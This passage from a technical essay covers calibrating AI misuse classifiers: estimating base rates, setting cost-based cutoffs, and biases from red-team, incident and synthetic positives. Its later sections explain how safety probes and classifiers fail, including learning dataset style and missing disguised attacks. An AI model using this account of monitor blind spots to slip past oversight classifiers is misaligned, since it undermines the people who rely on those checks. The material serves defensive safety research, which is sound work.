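Statisticians have also built the estimation of τ into the fitting of the case-control model. Quan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient semi-supervised inference for logistic regression under case-control studies*, add a random sample of unlabelled examples from the population. Bayes' theorem relates how common some content x is among negatives to how common it is in all traffic:

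P(x | harmless) / P(x) = [1 − P(misuse | x)] / (1 − τ).

Content that rarely occurs in misuse is slightly more common among negatives than in traffic as a whole, and content typical of misuse is less common. For any kind of content, we can take the ratio of its frequency among negatives to its frequency in all traffic. The case-control sample already gives the logistic model's weights, so comparing this ratio for two kinds of content with different scores determines the intercept. Averaging the model's probabilities over all traffic then gives the misuse rate τ. In practice, Quan and colleagues estimate all of these together by maximum likelihood. In their simulations, the unlabelled data removed the bias in the intercept and made the weights more precise.

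The method requires the logistic model to be correct, the positives and negatives to be random draws from their classes, and the unlabelled sample to come from the same population. At least one feature must also help predict the label. If none did, positives, negatives and traffic would have the same feature distribution whatever the value of τ.

Rare misuse comes close to that last failure. In the running example, a raw score of 0.9 corresponds to a live probability of 0.36%, so conversations with that score are only about 0.4% less common among negatives than in all traffic. The difference becomes large only at scores where misuse makes up a large share of conversations, and the developer's 8,000 negatives probably include none with such scores. The estimate would therefore depend almost entirely on the logistic curve having the right shape where there are no data to check it.

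Summary figures from another study can also identify the intercept, without any unlabelled conversations. Suppose an outside audit finds misuse in 5 of every 10,000 conversations from new accounts. New accounts make up 50% of the developer's positives and 10% of the negatives, so the odds of misuse are five times as high for them as for traffic as a whole. Dividing the audit's figure by five gives a τ of one in 10,000.

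This works only if the audit used the same policy and unit, and if new accounts make up the same share of the developer's positives as of real misuse. Red teams often work from accounts created for testing, so the share among their positives could be very different. If new accounts made up 20% of real misuse, the estimate of τ from the same audit would be 2.5 in 10,000.

### When the classifier supplies its own base rate

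Averaging the corrected scores of live traffic mostly gives back the rate the developer assumed. If the developer assumes one in 10,000 and the true rate is one in 100,000, the average will be 0.99 in 10,000.

This average is also the result of the first round of the iteration that Saerens and colleagues proposed. The estimate moves by less than 1% in that round, so a program that stops when the change falls below 1% would stop immediately and appear to confirm the assumed rate. Hundreds more rounds would bring the estimate down to the true rate, but only if the false positive rate were exactly the one measured on held-out data.

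Using the classifier to estimate its own base rate also compounds its errors. If a new kind of harmless traffic raises the classifier's scores, the estimated τ goes up. The developer then subtracts a smaller constant from the log-odds, which raises the new traffic's scores further and raises the scores of all other conversations too. If the live false positive rate is 1.1% instead of 1.0%, the estimated τ is twelve times too high, and so are the corrected odds of every conversation.

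Pinterest's system avoids this loop because it uses its risk scores only to choose what to sample, and a separate labeller decides what counts as a violation. The developer can likewise use the misuse classifier to choose conversations for review, as long as unflagged conversations have a known chance of selection and the labels come from people or from a model that does not make the same mistakes as the classifier.

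## What an uncertain base rate does to scores and decisions

Even a careful estimate of τ is uncertain. Suppose the developer's best estimate is one in 10,000, but the true rate could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. More training examples will not narrow this range because case-control data contain no information about τ, as King and Zeng stress in their 2002 paper.

Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* calls this an identification problem, as opposed to a statistical problem, which shrinks as the sample grows. The developer needs outside information about τ, which can be a single value, an interval, or a probability distribution.

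### A single value

A conversation with a raw score of 0.999 has odds of 999 to 1 of being a positive in the training sample. The developer built that sample with one positive for every four negatives, or odds of 0.25, so the conversation's likelihood ratio is 999/0.25 = 3,996, which does not depend on τ. Multiplying this ratio by τ/(1 − τ) gives the live odds, and the table shows the resulting probabilities.

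| Raw score | Likelihood ratio | Corrected, τ = 1 in 100,000 | Corrected, τ = 1 in 10,000 | Corrected, τ = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 396 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.999 | 3,996 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.9999 | 39,996 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

A developer who uses only the best estimate of τ reports 0.29 for a raw score of 0.999, but if that estimate is off by a factor of ten, the correct score could be 0.04 or 0.80. An error of that size shifts the log-odds of every conversation by 2.3 in either direction, about as much as raising the raw score from 0.999 to 0.9999 would.

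Greenland (2009) objects in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* that assuming a single value amounts to complete certainty about an unknown number. A confidence interval calculated from a single assumed base rate reflects only the sampling error in the classifier's weights. With enough training data, the interval becomes very narrow, but it may be centered on the wrong number. Gustafson and Greenland (2009) warn in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* that such intervals quickly stop covering the truth as the assumed value becomes less accurate.

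### An interval

A corrected score always rises with τ, so the developer can find its lowest and highest values by calculating it at both ends of an interval for τ. For a raw score of 0.999, these values are 0.04 and 0.80.

King and Zeng illustrate the method with an example of Manski's, in which 60% of people with heart disease smoke and 49% of people without it do. If nothing is known about how common heart disease is, a smoker's risk could be anything between 0 and 1. Manski showed that the data still limit comparisons. Smokers' risk must be between 1 and about 1.6 times that of non-smokers, where 1.6 is the odds ratio. King and Zeng simplified his limit on the difference between the two risks to

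(√OR − 1) / (√OR + 1),

where OR is the odds ratio. Here that is 11 percentage points.

They then suppose researchers know the rate of heart disease to be between 5% and 15%. A smoker's risk is now between 6% and 18%, and a non-smoker's between 4% and 12%. The ratio of the two risks narrows to between 1.46 and 1.53, although each risk is still uncertain by a factor of three.

Comparisons between conversations are similarly stable when the probabilities are low. In the developer's table, misuse is between 8 and 11 times as likely at a raw score of 0.99 as at 0.9, across the whole range of τ. The ratio depends more on τ at higher scores. Misuse is 9.7 times as likely at 0.999 as at 0.99 with the lowest base rate, but only 2.8 times as likely with the highest, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

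To allow for sampling error as well, King and Zeng simulate many plausible sets of model coefficients, calculate both limits for each set, and report the range from the low end of the lower limits to the high end of the upper ones. A 95% interval built this way covers the truth at least 95% of the time, if τ lies within the limits assumed for it. In *Rare Events Logistic Regression for Dichotomous Dependent Variables with relogit*, Choirat, Gandrud and colleagues (2017) document software that does this calculation from a lower and an upper limit for τ. They reverse the guarantee, however, writing that the nominal coverage is at least as great as the actual coverage.

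King and Zeng call their method "robust Bayesian". A Bayesian analysis normally starts from one prior, a distribution that gives a weight to each possible value of τ. Their method starts from an interval for τ, and its results hold for every prior that puts all its weight inside that interval. This is a weaker assumption than a uniform prior, which gives equal weight to equal lengths of the interval.

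### A full prior

Sometimes an interval is too wide to help. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter Casey, who tested positive for a disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The test was new, and all 13,000 babies before her had tested negative. Her chance of having the disorder was 100% if the test's false positive rate was zero, but only 1.7% if the rate was 3 in 13,000, the top of the 95% confidence interval.

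Smith and colleagues gave the false positive rate a prior with a mean of one in 1,000, about as informative as seeing one false positive in 1,000 tests. Adding the 13,000 negative results lowered the mean to one in 14,000. They put this mean into the usual formula and got a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder. Follow-up tests showed that she did not. With two other priors, the updated means were one in 2,300 and one in 30,000, which imply chances of about 0.9% and 11%.

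A developer can handle an uncertain base rate by starting with a prior and updating it with labelled data. The prior might be equivalent to having seen one case of misuse in 10,000 conversations. If reviewers then label 10,000 random live conversations and find no misuse, the mean estimate of the base rate falls to one in 20,000, which is more useful than an estimate of zero. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) combines a prior with a classifier's outputs on unlabelled data in a similar way. The prior rules out the negative rates that black-box shift estimation can produce, but the method still relies on the label shift assumption.

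King and Zeng support using a prior when good outside information exists, but they object to "diffuse" priors, which researchers choose to express ignorance. Spreading a prior more widely tends to move its mean towards 0.5, which is a strong claim about a rare event. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1, a conversation with a raw score of 0.999 would get a corrected score of 0.9997.

The corrected score depends on the shape of the prior, even within the developer's range. A prior uniform in τ has a mean of 5 in 10,000 and gives a corrected score of 0.67, while one uniform in log τ has a mean of 2.1 in 10,000 and gives 0.46. Both priors sound neutral, and more training data would not help the developer choose between them. Economists have the same problem with models that their data cannot determine. According to *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*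 (2026), robust Bayesian methods have revealed that in some applications much of the apparent information came from the prior.

But an interval also needs justifying. Greenland points out that a sharp limit may exclude the true value, that widening the interval may make it uninformative, and that an interval doesn't show which of its values are more plausible. The developer has no particular reason to set the upper limit at one in 1,000. With an upper limit of one in 500, the corrected score could be as high as 0.89.

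King and Zeng agree that researchers should justify their limits, and they offer a compromise for those who cannot rule out values beyond them. In a study of bacterial pneumonia among people with HIV, they put 99% of the weight on rates between 9.7% and 29% and spread the other 1% evenly over values outside that range, up to 60%. Other reasonable ways of spreading the 1% barely changed their intervals. The developer should not copy this choice when calculating a mean, because spreading 1% of the weight evenly between 0 and 60% would add 30 in 10,000 to the mean of τ, which is 30 times the best estimate.

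Gustafson and Greenland simulated the effect of wrong priors. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 96% to 97% of the time when a prior was too spread out in two of its settings, and 90% to 92% of the time when it put too much weight on tiny effects. An overconfident prior for τ would probably do more harm, because the data in those simulations could partly correct the prior, while case-control data can't correct a prior for τ. For a rare event, a cautious developer can spread the prior over several powers of ten and put little weight on implausible rates.

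### Averaging the scores or averaging the rates

Suppose the developer thinks the three rates in the table are equally likely. For a raw score of 0.999, the three corrected scores average 0.37, but correcting once with the average of the three rates, 3.7 in 10,000, gives 0.60.

To see why the gap arises, suppose one in ten misuse conversations gets a raw score of about 0.999. Harmless conversations get that score 1/3,996 as often, or in about 25 of every million harmless conversations.

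| True rate | Misuse with this score, per million | Harmless with this score, per million | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 25 | 0.29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 0.80 |
| All three together | 111 | 75 | 0.60 |

If misuse is common, 125 conversations per million get this score, but if it is very rare, only 26 do. Finding one is therefore evidence that misuse is common. This evidence changes the weights on the three base rates from a third each to 0.14 for the lowest, 0.19 for the middle and 0.67 for the highest. The corrected scores average 0.60 with the new weights, compared with 0.37 with equal weights, which ignore this evidence.

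Winkler and Smith (2004), in *On Uncertainty in Medical Testing*, show that using the mean rate is correct for a single new case if uncertainty about the base rate is independent of uncertainty about the test's error rates. Several readers had told them to average the probabilities instead, which would have given 14% rather than 5% in Casey's case. This mistake raised her estimate because the uncertain number was the false positive rate, and a positive result is evidence that false positives are common.

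The figure of 0.37 is the share of misuse reviewers should expect if they collect 1,000 conversations with this score, however long that takes, and ignore how quickly the conversations arrived.

### Errors that do not cancel

That pile will contain about 38, 286 or 800 cases of misuse, depending on the true rate. An analyst who scored each conversation 0.60 and treated the errors as independent would predict 600 cases, give or take about 30, which is wrong at all three rates.

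An error in τ pushes every corrected score in the same direction, so it does not average out in a large total as chance differences between conversations do. The analyst should therefore calculate the total separately for each plausible rate and report the range, instead of adding up uncertain scores and attaching a small margin of error. For a million live conversations, the developer's range for τ gives a total of 10 to 1,000 cases.

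Because the base rate causes so much of the error, labeling a few conversations can reduce it quickly. A random sample of 30 conversations from the pile should contain about one case of misuse at the lowest base rate, nine at the middle rate and 24 at the highest. A surprising count could also mean the likelihood ratio is wrong.

### A cutoff based on costs

The developer does not always need an exact probability to make a decision. At Elkan's threshold, flagging a conversation and letting it through cost the same on average. Written as odds, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The live odds are the likelihood ratio times τ/(1 − τ), so the developer should flag a conversation when

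likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − τ)/τ.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, derive the same quantity as a slope on the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold below its best value would add too many false alarms for each extra case caught.

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the cutoffs are:

| τ | Likelihood ratio cutoff | Raw score cutoff |
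|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.996 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.96 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.71 |

Throughout this range of τ, the developer should flag conversations with raw scores above 0.996 and let those below 0.71 through. The right decision depends on the true rate only for conversations with scores in between. Provost and Fawcett recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis. In one of their examples, uncertain costs gave slopes between 0.2 and 0.5, and the same classifier was best throughout. When the slopes ran from 0.5 to 3, each of three classifiers was best for part of the range.

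The developer can also calculate how wrong the base rate estimate would have to be to change a decision. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* assesses medical tests by how robust they are to uncertainty about prevalence. At a raw score of 0.999, flagging is the better choice unless misuse is rarer than about one in 400,000, a fortieth of the best estimate. At 0.9, flagging is better only if misuse is more common than one in 3,600.

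If the developer has a prior, only its mean matters for setting the cutoff. The average cost per conversation is

τ × (1 − recall) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − τ) × (false positive rate) × (cost of a false alarm),

which is a straight-line function of τ. With equal weight on the three rates, the mean of 3.7 in 10,000 gives a likelihood ratio cutoff of 27, or a raw score of 0.87. Averaging the three cutoffs would give 370, which is far too high.

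The earlier warning-sign classifier shows why the mean base rate leads to a lower cutoff than the best estimate does. Two warning signs have a likelihood ratio of 35. The table gives the total loss per million conversations, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 100.

| Policy | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 37,000 |
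| Flag two signs | 10,650 | 16,500 | 75,000 | 34,000 |

Flagging nothing leads to a smaller loss at two of the three base rates, including the best estimate. Flagging conversations with two signs still leads to a smaller loss on average, because it reduces the loss so much when misuse is common.

A developer who has only an interval for the base rate could choose the policy with the lowest worst-case loss. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes a similar rule for economic policy, which guards against every prior that the data cannot revise. Here both policies do worst at the top of the interval, one in 1,000, so the developer would choose as if that rate were certain, even though it may be little more than a guess.

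The same work also calculates regret, the extra cost of a policy compared with the best choice at the true rate. Flagging nothing could cost up to 25,000 extra and flagging two signs up to 9,650 extra, so flagging two signs has the smaller maximum regret. This calculation uses both ends of the interval, and the greatest regret always occurs at one of them.

### A threshold set by review capacity

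Many teams instead flag as many conversations as their reviewers can read. Provost and Fawcett show how to choose the best set of cases when a workforce can handle only a fixed number. With a single classifier, the developer takes the highest-scoring conversations, which requires neither τ nor the costs of errors.

Uncertainty about the base rate τ also leaves precision unknown. Suppose reviewers can read about 10,000 of every million conversations, which is close to what the developer's classifier flags at a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1%. They will find about 9, 90 or 900 cases of misuse, depending on τ, so precision could be 0.09%, 0.9% or 8%. The number of flags hardly helps to distinguish these possibilities, because at a fixed threshold a hundredfold increase in misuse raises it by only 9%.

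Review capacity also doesn't determine whether the team is the right size. If the lowest-scoring conversation in the queue has a likelihood ratio of 100, its chance of being misuse is about one in 1,000, one in 100 or one in 11, for base rates of one in 100,000, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 respectively. Whether it is worth a reviewer's time still depends on τ.

### When the base rate changes

Provost and Fawcett note that the amount of fraud changes from month to month and from place to place. The amount of misuse could vary too. Suppose its rate is 0.4 in 10,000 for eleven months and 7.6 in 10,000 for one month, after instructions for an attack spread online. The yearly average is one in 10,000. A correction based on that average turns a raw score of 0.999 into 0.29 all year, when it should be 0.14 in a quiet month and 0.75 during the outbreak.

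A developer who knows the new base rate can easily change the intercept. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a way to estimate that rate from any classifier's probabilities, without new labels. The method consistently beat Saerens and colleagues' expectation-maximization approach on standard datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs. These results are weak evidence that it would work for misuse, because it assumes label shift, which may not hold there.

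Base rates also differ between groups of users. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) corrects each group's scores with that group's rate. In the earlier audit example, new accounts produced half of all misuse and a tenth of other traffic, and 5 in 10,000 of their conversations were misuse. The rate for older accounts was therefore about 0.56 in 10,000. After correction with these rates, a raw score of 0.999 becomes 0.67 for a new account and 0.18 for an older one.

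Correcting each group with its own base rate is valid only if misuse looks the same in both groups and harmless traffic does too. If the classifier already uses account age as a feature, correcting by group counts that evidence twice. Separate rates also require more labels. Finding 30 cases in each group takes about 60,000 random labels for new accounts and 540,000 for older ones, compared with 300,000 for a single overall rate.

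Separate cutoffs also treat users differently depending on the age of their accounts. With the same costs as before, the likelihood ratio cutoff would be 20 for new accounts and 180 for older ones, so a harmless user with a new account could be flagged on evidence one-ninth as strong as an older account would require. The cost formula gives every false alarm the same weight, so the developer has to decide separately whether this difference is fair.

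Enforcement can change the rate too. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are misuse, and the classifier blocks 90 of them. If each blocked attacker starts two more conversations to try again, there are now 280 misuse conversations, and the rate has nearly tripled without any new attackers. If the developer bans the attackers and they stay away, the rate falls instead. A rate measured before the classifier goes live may therefore soon be wrong.

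The cost-based cutoff is calculated for a fixed τ, so it can lead to a bad decision when enforcement deters misuse. Suppose the misuse rate is one in 1,000 when the developer flags nothing, and one in 100,000 when the developer flags conversations with two warning signs. At the lower rate, flagging costs 10,650 and stopping appears to cost 1,000. But if the developer stops, misuse returns to one in 1,000 and the cost rises to 100,000. The developer should compare the policies at the misuse rate each would produce, and in that comparison flagging costs far less.

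## When the positives come from red teams and incident reports

In King and Zeng's liver cancer example, the hospital's patients differed from the general public both in having the disease and in having sought care. King and Zeng note that scholars of war can avoid this problem more easily. They usually have a census of conflicts and choose which ones enter the data, while medical researchers depend on patients' decisions to see a doctor.

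A developer of a misuse classifier is in the same position as the medical researcher. The 2,000 positives in the running example are attacks that testers thought of and incidents that somebody noticed, but the intercept correction and the weighted loss both treat them as a random sample of real misuse.

### An error that varies with the input

Suppose for now that all the positives come from a red team. Write p_red-team(x) for how common content x is among these positives, p_misuse(x) for how common it is in real misuse, and p_harmless(x) for how common it is in other traffic. A model that fits the training sample perfectly gives

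sample log-odds = ln[p_red-team(x) / p_harmless(x)] + ln[ȳ / (1 − ȳ)].

The intercept correction replaces the last term with ln[τ / (1 − τ)]. The true live log-odds are

live log-odds = ln[p_misuse(x) / p_harmless(x)] + ln[τ / (1 − τ)],

and subtracting this from the corrected version leaves

corrected log-odds = live log-odds + ln[p_red-team(x) / p_misuse(x)].

The extra term is zero everywhere only if the red team reproduces the real mix of misuse. Otherwise it varies with x, so changing the constant cannot remove it. Class weights cannot remove it either, because they multiply every positive by the same number and leave the mix of positives unchanged.

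The error also cannot have the same sign for every kind of misuse. Each distribution adds up to one, so a red team that over-represents some kinds must under-represent others.

### Blatant and disguised misuse

Suppose the user's purpose is blatant in 90% of real misuse cases and disguised in the other 10%. The red team finds blatant attacks uninteresting, so only 20% of its examples are blatant and 80% are disguised. Among harmless conversations, 0.01% look like blatant misuse and 1% look like disguised misuse. The base rate of misuse is one in 10,000, and the developer knows it.

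| | Blatant | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Training positives | 400 | 1,600 |
| Expected training negatives | 0.8 | 80 |
| Raw score | 0.998 | 0.952 |
| Corrected score | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| True live probability | 0.47 | 0.001 |

The corrected odds are 4.5 times too low for the blatant pattern and 8 times too high for the disguised one. A reviewer who suspends accounts when the estimated chance of misuse exceeds 30% would suspend none of the blatant cases.

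Adding up the corrected scores would not reveal the problem. Over a million conversations, they sum to 111 expected cases, only 11% more than the true 100. But they assign 32 of those cases to the blatant pattern, which really has 90, and 79 to the disguised pattern, which really has 10. The total is nearly right because the correction starts from an assumed 100 cases and distributes them in the red team's proportions. If misuse made up a tiny share of the conversations in both patterns, the total would be almost exactly 100 for any red-team mix.

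The ranking is correct here only because the disguised pattern is so common in harmless traffic. If both patterns occurred in 0.01% of harmless conversations, the true probabilities would be 0.47 for blatant and 0.09 for disguised, but the corrected scores would be 0.17 and 0.44. A team that reviews the highest scores first would then start with the disguised conversations, even though the blatant ones are more likely to be misuse.

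Recall measured on held-out red-team examples is wrong too. In the original example, a threshold that flags only the blatant pattern catches 90% of real misuse but 20% of the red team's attacks. A developer who sees the 20% might lower the threshold to also flag the disguised pattern. That would catch ten more cases per million conversations but would also raise about 10,000 more false alarms.

The same mistake distorts estimates of τ that rely on recall. At the threshold that flags only the blatant pattern, the flag rate is 0.019% and the false positive rate is 0.01%. With these rates and a recall of 0.2, the black-box formula gives a base rate of 4.5 in 10,000, instead of the 1 in 10,000 it gives with the correct recall of 0.9.

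### Two assumptions about selection

Researchers who train classifiers from labelled positives and a pool of unlabelled examples have names for these conditions. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, define the propensity score e(x) as the probability that a positive with content x receives a label. If c is the average of e(x) over all positives, then

frequency of x among labelled positives = [e(x) / c] × p_misuse(x).

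The extra term is therefore ln[e(x)/c]. If positives are "selected completely at random", e(x) equals c for every x and the term is zero. If they are "selected at random", a potentially misleading name, the chance of selection depends only on the example's features. Bekker and Davis give the example of patients, whose chance of seeing a doctor depends on their symptoms and socioeconomic status.

They also describe a kind of biased selection that does less damage. If positives that look more like negatives are less likely to be labeled, the classifier still ranks examples correctly, because the extra term is then largest where the true probability is highest and only stretches the scores apart. Incident reports may be biased in roughly this way, since obvious misuse is easier to notice. A red team that looks for attacks resembling ordinary requests creates the opposite bias, which is why the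 ranking in the example flipped.

A propensity score describes incidents better than it describes red-team attacks, because incidents are selected from real events while red teams invent their examples. The ratio p_red-team(x)/p_misuse(x) still makes sense for invented attacks if real users sometimes do something similar. If they never do, the ratio is infinite. The ratio is zero for any real kind of misuse that the red team overlooks.

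### How each source selects

Red teams favor difficult examples and the risks they have in mind. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes red-team datasets as "far from neutral", because practitioners decide which risks to include and what counts as a good prompt. Most of these datasets are in English. In *StepSafe* (2026), a study of unsafe actions by AI agents, adding 512 red-teamed examples to the training set multiplied the share of one category of violation by 3.2 and roughly doubled the shares of two others, while the most common categories lost share. The red team had deliberately concentrated on violations that were rare in the recorded agent behavior.

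People outside the AI companies can't easily measure how much red-team attacks differ from real ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two public attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most real queries are harmless, so this comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to find out.

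Red-team examples are also less varied than the same number of independent examples, because a tester often writes many versions of one idea. Kaur applies the standard adjustment for clustered samples, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ for clusters of m examples with correlation ρ. If the developer's 2,000 positives came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 590 independent ones.

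Incident reports are selected differently, because they contain only the misuse that a developer's existing detectors and investigators caught. Suppose they catch 90% of blatant misuse and 10% of disguised misuse. Blatant cases then make up 99% of the incidents. A classifier trained on them learns to find the kind of misuse that was already being caught, and it gives disguised conversations odds of misuse that are about eight times too low.

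Published incident reports also overrepresent notable cases. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which the company calls atypical, involve suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. Anthropic disrupted every operation in the report, so the report leaves out any misuse the company failed to detect. Only one case involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models, so the report may be a poor guide to how people might misuse those models.

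A list of every account a company bans would be less selective. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The most common use was making offensive tools, at 67.3% of the accounts. A developer could use such shares to estimate the mix of detected misuse, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that ban figures reflect a company's investment in detection, so the shares may change when the company changes its detectors.

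*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, favours surprising or controversial events. The database contains only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media, almost all of them drawn from reports in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that public incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

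Database entries also do not always describe single cases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Of the twelve matching entries for 2025, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests and three combined many cases. A developer who used all twelve as positives would be training partly on red-team results. Mandatory reporting may not produce more typical cases. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, and does not require public disclosure.

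Synthetic positives reflect the model that wrote them and the instructions it received. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a pipeline that gives each of 74 open-source language models a definition of a risk and has it write risky examples with harmless counterparts. The number of pairs varies by model, so the final mix depends partly on how much each model writes. Using many generators makes the examples more varied, but there is no reason to expect their proportions to match those of real misuse.

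Mixing sources can cancel some of these biases. In the two-pattern example, combining about 11% red-team attacks with 89% detected incidents would reproduce the real mix. But the developer would have to know the real mix to choose those percentages, and with more than two patterns, a blend of two sources usually won't match the real share of every pattern.

### When the classifier learns the source

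The extra term can also come from features that have nothing to do with harm. Suppose 95% of the red team's examples share a house style, such as long and carefully punctuated requests, compared with 1% of both real misuse and harmless traffic. The style is unrelated to misuse in live traffic, but the classifier will learn it as strong evidence from the training sample. Corrected odds will then be 95 times too high for conversations with the style and about 20 times too low for those without it. A real attack written without the style, with a true probability of 0.5, would get a corrected score of about 0.05.

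Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how well attack classifiers transfer to new sources. The training data had 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. Eleven of these were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could label their examples correctly just by recognising the dataset. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but this fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Accuracy varied widely between datasets. The probe caught only 43% of one set of harmful requests and flagged 17% of a set of ordinary business emails.

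A separate classifier could identify which dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven remedies, including reweighting the examples and balancing the classes, and the best improved accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.7 percentage points. Recognising the source may not explain the whole gap, however. Disabling 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets hardly changed the AUROC, possibly because other features carried the same information.

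Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes that were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources. They then had a language model rewrite the harmful requests to make the topic harmless while keeping the grammar and length the same. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When the language model also paraphrased the harmless versions, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently relied on the requests' wording.

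*AgentRedBench* (2026) reports a similar failure in a classifier that read a user's request and a tool's response, and had to judge the response. The classifier made no errors on held-out data, but it flagged 80% of harmless responses when the researchers paired them with requests from the attack set. It had partly learned to recognise where the request came from.

Developers try to prevent this by making positives and negatives look alike. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that synthetic prompts tend to be too grammatical and explicit, so it bases each one on the length, tone and vocabulary of a realistic request, and gives harmful and harmless examples the same styles. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, took requests from 31 public red-team datasets and had Claude rewrite each one as a real person would type it, then write a harmless twin that kept as many of the same words as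 possible. When a word kept appearing on only one side, they used it on the other side in later pairs.

Pairing red-team attacks with harmless twins resembles King and Zeng's remedy of comparing cancer patients with healthy people who took the same test. It narrows the results in the same way, which is a serious restriction for a misuse classifier. If every attack had a harmless twin of the same pattern, 20% of the negatives would look blatant and 80% disguised, as among the positives. The pattern would then be no evidence of misuse in the sample, although in live traffic the odds of misuse are 900 times higher for the blatant pattern than for the disguised one. A classifier can learn from such pairs what makes a request harmful, but subtracting 7.82 from its log-odds will not turn its scores into live probabilities.

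### Why developers use these positives anyway

Misuse found in real traffic may include no examples of the attacks that matter most. If one conversation in 100 million helps someone work towards a weapon, a developer who waits for positives from traffic will have almost none to train on, and each will come from a conversation in which the model has already given that help. Red teams and language models can supply examples of severe misuse before anyone attempts it.

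A red team's mix of blatant and disguised attempts may also be a reasonable forecast of future misuse. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, observe that spammers and malware authors adapt quickly to detection while harmless content changes slowly. Suppose the developer's classifier blocks blatant misuse, and attackers respond until 80% of their attempts are disguised, as in the red team's sample. If the number of attempts stays the same, scores based on the red team's mix are now correct, while scores based on the mix in past traffic would be wrong.

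Robustness can matter more than calibration. A developer that wants to stop a determined attacker cares about the easiest way past the classifier, even if few people currently use it. Red teaming provides better evidence about this than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. If one benchmark prompt in 1,000 would succeed against the unsafe system and one in 2,000 against the safe one, a single failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as a clean result on roughly 4,400 prompts.

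One can also read the red team's bias as a judgement about costs. Under the cost-based cutoff, multiplying the odds by 8 has the same effect as multiplying the cost of a miss by 8. A classifier trained on the red team's attacks gives odds that are 8 times too high for disguised attacks and 4.5 times too low for blatant ones, so it acts as if missing a disguised attack were 36 times as bad as missing a blatant one. That may be close to what the developer wants if disguised attacks come from more capable people. But it would be an accident of how the red team spent its time, and a developer who wants to treat severe misuse as worse can do so openly by setting a different threshold for it.

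These arguments justify collecting such positives and using them to train a classifier. They do not justify reading its corrected scores as probabilities.

### Reweighting with a sample of real misuse

If the developer knew the real mix, it could weight each positive by p_misuse(x)/p_red-team(x). Each blatant example would count 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times and each disguised one 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 times. The 400 blatant examples would have a total weight of 1,800 and the 1,600 disguised ones 200, which restores the 90/10 split. The usual intercept correction would then give the right scores.

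Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, use the same principle when only some positives have labels. A labelled positive with a propensity of 0.1 stands for ten positives, so they give it a weight of ten. They prove that this estimate of a classifier's error is right on average if the propensities are correct. If the propensities are too low, the weights are too large and the model overestimates how common positives are.

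The weights are hard to find because, as Bekker and colleagues explain, positives and unlabelled data are not enough to determine them. If some kind of content rarely has a positive label, it may rarely be misuse, or people may rarely notice when it is. Their practical method assumes that selection depends on only some of the features, then estimates the propensities and the classifier together. It improved their classifiers even when they did not know how the positives had been selected, but the developer would still need a reason to believe the assumption.

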